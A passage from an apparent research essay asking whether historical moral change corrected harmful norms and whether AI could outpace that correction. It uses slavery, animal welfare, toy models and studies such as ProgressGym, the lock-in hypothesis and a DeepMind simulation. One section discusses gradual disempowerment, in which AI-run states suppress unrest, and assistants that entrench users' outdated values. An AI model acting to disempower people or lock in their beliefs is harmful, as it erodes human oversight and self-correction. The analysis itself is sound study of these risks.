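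Railton starts with one person, Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk because it reminds him of home. But he is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. If he happens to drink something clear and feels better, he may begin to want clear drinks, even if he never finds out why they help. Experience can bring people's wants closer to their real interests even when they don't understand the cause.

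He then applies a similar idea to societies. Roughly, he thinks a social arrangement is morally better the closer it comes to what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. His argument about history goes approximately like this:

1. An arrangement that ignores a group's interests leaves its members worse off than they need to be.
2. People in that position tend to be discontented, even if they can't yet say what they want instead.
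3. Their discontent is costly to others, because they may work badly, run away, strike or riot.
4. The people in charge can often reduce these costs by taking the group's interests into account.
5. So norms that ignore a group tend to be less stable, and over time norms tend to take more people's interests into account.

Suppose a mine owner forbids miners to sing underground and also forbids them to leave when they smell gas. The miners grumble about the singing rule, but they strike over the gas rule because it gets them killed. The owner cares only about his profits, so he abolishes the gas rule and keeps the singing rule. Both sides acted out of self-interest, and the owner learned nothing about justice. But the change still corrected an error, because it removed the harmful rule and kept the fairly harmless one.

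A change driven by interests may therefore still have corrected errors. Whether it did depends on why people's interests favored the change. If the harm caused the unrest and the unrest caused the reform, the process responded to harm, even if nobody involved was trying to find out what was right.

Tam summarises cases from Anderson in which enslaved people in the French Caribbean and the American South resisted by escaping, breaking tools and defending themselves. The authorities responded by granting them rights such as Saturday afternoons off and a formal way to complain about abuse. These concessions improved particular rules, but the people remained enslaved.

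### When unrest does not lead to correction

Railton recognised that ideology and repression can prevent discontent from having this effect. How often they do so depends on what repression costs. Suppose a norm brings the rulers 100 a year but causes unrest that would cost them 140. They would do better to give it up. If they can prevent the unrest by spending 30 on soldiers, however, they still gain 70 and will keep the norm, even though the people who live under it suffer just as much.

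Slaveholders in the Americas kept revolts rare through terror. Brown told 80,000 Hours that a slave who broke a rule could lose an ear or an arm. People who escaped were easy to identify by their skin colour, so their freedom was fragile. Only the revolt that began in Saint-Domingue in 1791 overthrew slavery in an entire colony. If harm alone determined the order in which societies abandoned norms, slavery should have been among the first to go.

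Some groups can't mobilise at all. Six-year-olds with broken feet could not organise a strike, and the children killed by cars could not protest. Those children's parents could, but thousands of grieving families in different cities were much harder to organise than a few dozen manufacturers.

The threat of unrest can also protect a harmful norm when the people who profit from the norm are the ones likely to rebel. Brown doubts that London could have regulated slavery in its American colonies before the Revolution, because slaveholders would have found any interference too threatening. The colonists rebelled even over an act that lowered the duty on tea.

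Even successful unrest may benefit people other than those who took part, as the farm labourers found in 1832. Rulers only have to satisfy enough people to end the danger, and winning over shopkeepers may be easier than raising farm wages. Railton's mechanism is probably real, but it responds to how much disruption a group can cause as well as to how badly the group fares under a norm.

### Laws that protect animals

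People sometimes make sacrifices to protect beings that can neither help nor threaten them, which would be rare if interests were the whole explanation. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give the example of support for animal welfare laws. Hens can't vote, riot or refuse to work, and people who vote for larger cages pay more for the eggs they buy. In 2018, about 63 percent of California's voters approved minimum space requirements for hens, pigs and calves, although opponents warned that food prices would rise.

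Each voter pays only a little for the law, while the largest costs fall on farmers, many of them in other states. Some egg producers had already switched to cage-free barns and stood to gain. These facts explain why the law met less resistance, but not why millions of people who owned no hens wanted it. Cofnas explains most of the liberal trend by self-interest, but he had to rely on empathy for this law.

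People's interests do help to explain the limits of animal protection laws. In 1835 Parliament outlawed bull-baiting and cockfighting, which were popular with poor people, but fox hunting, a sport of the landed classes, remained legal in England until 2005. The laws also allow most farm animals to be kept in intensive farms. Brown compares eating meat with earlier attitudes to slavery, since people know that the animals suffer but rarely have to see it.

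Like Cofnas, Buchanan and Powell link concern for outsiders to safety. According to *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Brownstein and Kelly's review of their book, Buchanan and Powell argue that signs of danger, such as disease or competition for resources, trigger hostility to outsiders, but they mainly credit explicit moral reasoning with widening people's concern. Brownstein and Kelly find this too intellectual. They argue that reasoning was only one of many causes and relied on norms and institutions built up over thousands of years. On either account, security helps to explain why voters were able to care about hens, but it wasn't enough to make them care.

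### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by the role power played in them. Several judgments are uncertain, and some reforms need two rows because they treated some people differently from others.

| Case | What power did | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| British slave trade before 1787 | Blocked correction | Few people were yet campaigning against it |
| Abolition of the slave trade, 1807 | Interests do not explain the change well | Low sugar prices may have weakened the planters |
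| Emancipation act, 1833 | Partly forced to correct, by rebellion and mass campaigning | The campaign might have succeeded without the rebellion |
| American city streets, 1920s | Blocked correction | Many voters also wanted faster cars |
| Votes for men of property, 1832 | Forced to correct | Peaceful pressure may have been enough |
| Votes for farm labourers, 1832 | Blocked correction | None on the outcome |
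| Animal welfare laws | Interests explain the gaps in the laws but not the laws | Each voter's costs were small |

Footbinding doesn't fit any of these categories well. If Mackie is right, parents corrected an error together once they could trust one another to stop. If Bossen and Gates are right, nobody forced the parents to stop, and they might have kept binding their daughters' feet for as long as handwork paid. Even then, the harm may have helped end the custom, because a painless one could have survived as a habit after it stopped being useful.

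## What follows for the claim that AI would outrun moral learning

A mine owner who abolishes a deadly rule because his miners strike corrects an error without learning anything about justice. The skeptic overlooks such cases when arguing that, because societies did not change their values through careful learning, AI threatens nothing worth preserving where values are concerned. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what used to remove harmful norms and whether it would still do so with AI.

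### A toy calculation

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has counted harmful practices. Suppose a society adopts two new harmful practices each year, and each lasts 30 years. After the first 30 years, old practices end as fast as new ones arrive, so about 60 (2 × 30) are in force at any time. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | New harmful practices a year | Years each one lasts | Number in force |
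|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Ten times the arrivals, same delay | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Arrivals and correction both ten times faster | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Ten times the arrivals, and AI shortens part of the delay | 20 | 21 | 420 |
| No correction, before AI | 2 | Forever | 100 after 50 years, and rising |
| No correction, ten times the arrivals | 20 | Forever | 1,000 after 50 years, and rising |

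The figure of 420 is for the case where AI shortens the argument about a harm from ten years to one but can't shorten the 20 years the harm takes to appear. This is probably the most realistic case, because AI might help people weigh evidence and draft laws, but children would take as long as ever to grow up.

The table doesn't depend on how correction happens, so it applies whether a parliament studies a practice for 30 years and then bans it or workers put up with it for 29 years and then riot. The skeptic's conclusion that AI would outrun nothing follows only if harmful practices last forever. AI would then add harms faster, but there would be no correction to outrun. Evidence that nobody corrected harms on purpose doesn't show that harms were never corrected.

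The table treats every ending as a correction, but drift ends harmful practices as readily as harmless ones. Suppose the society also adopts eight harmless practices a year. Under drift, both kinds last equally long, so a fifth of the practices in force are harmful, whatever the speed. With error correction, harmless practices might last 90 years and harmful ones 30, so about 8 percent of those in force are harmful (60 of 780). If both kinds then arrive ten times as fast, new practices accumulate before the harmful ones have lasted long enough to be abandoned. The harmful share rises to about 17 percent after 30 years and takes another 60 to return to 8 percent.

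A faster pace therefore worsens the mix of practices only where error correction existed, although the number of harmful ones rises either way.

### How much of the objection survives

The skeptic can repair the argument by replacing learning with error correction:

1. Applied to values, the speed argument describes a loss only if harmful norms used to end sooner than harmless ones.
2. They did not.
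3. So, applied to values, the speed argument describes no loss.

This argument is valid, but its second premise is much harder to defend than the claim that nobody was being careful. The Fijian fish taboos seem to have protected women who could not explain them. Slaves who escaped and broke tools won some concessions, and American voters repealed Prohibition after seeing its results. These cases are too few, and too obviously successful, to show how often harm hastened the end of a norm, but they make it hard to believe that societies never corrected their norms.

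Moral correction seems to have worked worst for those who needed it most, such as slaves, young children and animals. Few people copied them, and they could seldom cause enough disruption to force a change. The skeptic is close to right about these groups, so there is very little moral learning on their behalf for AI to outrun. People who can strike, leave or vote would probably lose more if AI outran moral learning.

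### Safeguards that nobody designed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people. If AI systems gradually took over human work, people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. The paper claims only that existing institutions give people some of what they want, not that they are just. Its argument suggests several ways AI could weaken unplanned correction.

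Kulveit and colleagues think societies develop "antibodies" to harmful ideas through experience, as they slowly and painfully did with spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. AI could generate and test new ideologies much faster, so people would have less time to become resistant to each one. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how long resistance used to take to develop. AI could also help people resist harmful ideas faster, as software filters did with spam.

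Slow change also leaves time to reverse course. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst past regimes relied on people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. A government with automated police and soldiers might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. If this made one in twenty harmful practices permanent, a society in the toy calculation would acquire one permanent harm every ten years at the old pace and one every year at ten times that pace. Correcting the other practices faster wouldn't lower that rate.

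Variety between societies protects people in two ways. Communities with very harmful customs may lose out to others, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as an imperfect guardrail. People can also learn by comparing societies. Antigua, for example, freed its slaves without an apprenticeship, and its estates kept operating. If most of the world took advice from a few similar AI systems, societies might have fewer differences to compare. But competition between groups probably took centuries to spread a single custom, and Hanson thinks the variety and pressure it requires had mostly disappeared before AI arrived. AI could therefore destroy less of this safeguard than of the others.

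Dependence on human cooperation is the most important of these safeguards. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century. States have needed taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Railton's mechanism, in which discontent becomes too damaging to ignore, relies on this dependence. In the earlier example, rulers who gained 100 from a norm gave it up because they would have lost 140 to unrest. If machines did most of the work and rulers lost only 40 to unrest, they would keep the norm without spending anything on soldiers.

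As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. This gives their argument some support, but Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, perhaps because it already had strong democratic institutions. Retired people in rich countries also keep their pensions, though few employers need their work, because they can vote. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes count for less when a government can function without its voters. That may be true eventually, but these cases suggest that institutions can keep protecting people long after the economy no longer depends on their work.

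Being needed can also be dangerous. Planters enslaved people for their labour, and would have had much less reason to buy slaves if machines had cut the cane. Being needed helps people mainly when they can withhold what others need, and slaves could do that only at terrible risk.

Any of these losses would take time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, assume uninterrupted AI progress. In the toy calculation, ten years at the faster pace would raise the number of harmful practices from 60 to 240. If the rate of new ones then fell back to two a year, the excess would disappear within 30 years, except for any practices that had become permanent. An interruption would help a great deal if it came while people could still correct harmful practices.

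### Two replies open to the skeptic

Slow moral change preserved bad norms as well as good ones. The British campaign against the slave trade began in 1787, but enslaved people gained full freedom only in 1838. If emancipation had come ten years earlier, hundreds of thousands of people could have spent those years free. Most English farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

The skeptic can therefore ask why correction should lag. If AI made harmful practices arrive ten times as fast but get corrected twenty times as fast, the number in force would fall from 60 to 30. This is possible, and anyone who thinks factory farming is a moral disaster has a strong reason to hope for it.

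Whether AI would outrun moral learning depends on what slowed moral learning in the past. If societies were slow because they lacked information or good arguments, AI could help a lot. But people in Britain had plenty of evidence about the slave trade by the 1790s, and those who profited from the trade caused much of the remaining delay. AI could help the defenders of a harmful practice as much as its opponents, and perhaps more if the defenders could afford better systems.

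The skeptic can also say that such a poor process is worth replacing. This seems right, but it is a reason to build a better one before losing the existing one. A smoke alarm that misses half of all fires needs replacing, but it should stay up until the new one arrives. It can also be hard to know what purpose an old custom served, as with the slow steps in preparing manioc.

Kitcher's method of discussion among representatives of everyone affected is one candidate for the replacement. AI might make this easier by translating, summarising evidence or finding people whom a proposal would harm. But people who have lived under a norm still have to explain what it was like, and others have to listen. If this takes as long as ever, the replacement would have the same problem of speed as the old process.

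### What to align AI to if values are unreliable

Anyone who wants to replace the process needs some idea of what the new one should aim at, and the skeptical view makes that harder to work out. Aligning an AI system means getting it to act on appropriate values. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) ask what those values should be if the origins of human values are a reason to distrust human values. They think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

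Suppose someone believes that baobabs are native to Australia, then discovers that a pill gave them this belief. The belief might still be true, but they no longer have a good reason to hold it. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments reason similarly about moral values. They claim that natural selection shaped these values, and that it favoured what helped people reproduce rather than what was morally true.

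Dale and Saad discuss natural selection, not drift or the interests of the powerful. But the skeptical view of history suggests a parallel argument:

1. Drift, habituation and interest-driven change largely produced people's present values.
2. None of these favours values because they are correct.
3. So people have little reason to trust their present values.
4. So they have little reason to align AI with those values.

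One response is for developers to aim for something other than people's present preferences, such as what people would want if they were fully informed and rational, what a fair vote would select, or what the true moral theory recommends. Dale and Saad show that debunking arguments affect all of these targets. Better-informed people might give up some of their values on learning where they came from, and the origins of a belief about which voting procedure is fair might cast doubt on it too. The most ambitious form of the argument undermines every judgment about what to aim for, including the judgment that AI should follow the true moral theory.

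A value's history could count against it even if morality depends on human attitudes. Suppose moral truths are whatever people would agree on after reflecting with full information. People might then drop a value once they knew its history.

Dale and Saad regard arguments against all values as the least plausible kind, and the history gives such arguments little support because norms have different origins. The motor industry promoted the idea of jaywalking and then supplied the statistics that seemed to justify it. Some supporters of Prohibition changed their minds after seeing its results, with no obvious financial reason to do so. People have more reason to trust the change of view on Prohibition than the one on jaywalking, although a norm with a bad origin can still be a good one.

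The parallel argument is also a problem for the skeptic. If present values are accidents, any values they drift into would be accidents too. Even if the skeptic is right that AI would not destroy a reliable process, that is no reason to expect good results from either giving present values to AI or letting them drift.

Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err towards changing their values too little, because a mistaken change could be catastrophic, while people can often later correct a mistaken failure to change. They suggest a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. As a test, they propose giving three copies of the language model GPT-4 different moral theories and fabricated evidence that evolution explains the belief that early death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person, who is in fact hypothetical,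 in return for a slightly larger budget. If any copy voted no, the parliament would do nothing.

This is still a proposal, not a result, and it relies on temporary inaction being fairly safe. They acknowledge that this assumption fails in situations such as combat or motorway driving. It would also have failed in Britain in 1800, when doing nothing meant leaving slavery in place. Requiring everyone's agreement in Parliament would have guarded well against new harms but made slavery harder to end.

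### Three attempts to model changing values

Some researchers have tried to study such problems with data and simulations. They mostly worry that AI will keep people's values from changing. The concern in the speed argument is too much change too quickly, but both worries could be right. In the toy calculation, faster change would increase the number of new harmful practices each year, and value lock-in would make each one last longer. If ten times as many arose each year and each lasted 60 years instead of 30, about 1,200 would be in force at once.

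The earliest of the three studies tried to learn the pattern of moral change from old texts. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, collected writing from 1221 to 2022, almost all of it in English, and used it to train two language models for each of nine centuries. These 18 models stood in for the people of their time. Qiu and colleagues then set other AI systems three tasks:

- follow the changing values from century to century
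- predict values in later centuries
- interact with the simulated people, who also learn from the AI, without holding back their moral development

Qiu and colleagues compared systems that updated to each century's preferences with systems that extended past trends into the future. With one common training method, the best system that extended trends scored 29.5 on the prediction task, and the best one that only updated scored 23.3. With another method, the scores were nearly equal, at 31.3 and 31.7 respectively. The researchers call these results exploratory.

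The historical models may not have represented their periods well either. Qiu and colleagues started from Llama 3 models, which had already been trained on modern text, and used another modern model to clean and modernise the old documents. They acknowledge that the resulting models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief and models a group of people and AI systems that learn from one another. The danger is that an AI system repeats what people told it, and they mistake the repetition for new evidence. In the model, the outcome changes when (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ equals 1, where N is the number of agents and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much people and AI trust each other.

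The study includes 15 simulations at each of three values. At 0.9, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth. At 1.0, they still did, but the group became overconfident. At 1.1, the group settled on a false belief every time. If the two kinds of trust are equal, a group of 101 agents reaches the critical point when both are 0.1, and a group of about a million reaches it when both are 0.001. On the model's assumptions, a large society could entrench a false belief even if people trusted AI very little. But nobody has shown how to measure real people's trust on this scale, and real people also have sources of evidence that don't pass through AI.

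The newest study comes from the company Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. The model represents each person's values as a point in space, and another point represents the values that would currently serve that person best. This best point moves as conditions change. At each step:

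1. People's values move towards the best point, because people learn from experience.
2. They also move towards the average values of people they know, with some random variation.
3. They also move towards the assistant's picture of what the person values.
4. The assistant updates its picture, but it averages over the past, so the picture is always somewhat out of date.

Tomašev and colleagues derive a formula for how far one person's values lag behind steadily changing conditions. The lag in steps is (1 + α/λ) / w, where α is the assistant's influence, λ is how fast the assistant updates, and w is how fast the person learns from experience. With the study's standard settings (α and λ both 0.1, and w 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without the assistant.

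If conditions changed ten times as fast, the lag would still be 40 steps, but the person's values would be ten times as far from the best ones. The toy calculation has the same problem, because a constant delay does more damage at a higher speed.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a large, sudden change in conditions. People whose assistants had little influence soon adapted, but those whose assistants had a lot of influence were still badly adapted when the simulation ended. They also kept using their assistants, because each assistant still agreed with its user. The researchers call this a "trust trap".

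They prove that, when conditions change steadily, more influence always makes the outcome worse. This follows largely from their model, in which the assistant knows only what its user used to value and never tells the user anything about the world. If it also helped people learn from experience twice as fast, the standard lag would fall from 40 steps back to 20. The proof is therefore a good argument against assistants that merely reflect their users' past views, but not against influential assistants in general.

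The model also describes groups losing their differences. If one group does best with values at +1 and another at −1, strong influence from other people pulls both to 0, which suits neither. The assistants don't affect where the groups end up in this calculation, because each assistant eventually catches up with its user. They do reduce variety in an extension of the model in which developers give all of them the same values.

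Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when a user falls behind, the assistant should have less influence and update faster. Reducing its influence alone can fail, because the assistant's outdated picture pulls the user back once that influence returns. Doing both works in the simulation because the assistant's settings respond directly to how far the user's values are from the best ones. Real developers would have to rely on indirect signs, and to choose those signs they would have to decide which values are better.

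### What the models assume about history

Each model needs a standard for good values, and its standard fits some views of the past better than others.

| Study | Standard for good values | Historical view it presupposes | What it would do if the skeptical view were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Closeness to the values of later centuries, in two of the three tasks | Societies learned, or some other process reliably improved their values | Learn to predict the results of power, habit and chance |
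| *The Lock-in Hypothesis* | Closeness to a truth about which agents receive evidence | Societies learn from evidence unless feedback interferes | Describe factual beliefs well but most changes in values badly |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Fit with current conditions | Mostly the view that useful customs spread without anyone planning them | Help people to adapt to whatever the powerful reward |

Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress, but two of their tasks reward a system for resembling later centuries. If a society became crueller, a system could score well on those tasks by becoming crueller too. Their data can't show whether values improved, or whether any improvement came from people learning or from selection favouring better customs.

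*The Lock-in Hypothesis* fits the pragmatists' view best, because the agents in its model would approach the truth if they didn't keep repeating one another's opinions. The model can apply to factual claims that matter morally, such as whether a punishment deters crime. Applying it to values themselves requires assuming that there is a right answer and that people receive evidence about it.

The Google DeepMind model is harder to classify. The people in it learn from experience, as the pragmatists say, but they don't have to understand why a value works or discuss it with anyone. Success in the model means fitting one's conditions, an idea from the same tradition as Boyd and Richerson's work. But no person or group in the model ever dies out, so it leaves out the competition between groups that Hanson considers essential.

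Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, and that attachment to older values might protect people while a society is abandoning human rights. In Los Angeles in 1925, an assistant that helped people fit in with current conditions would have taught them to laugh at jaywalkers.
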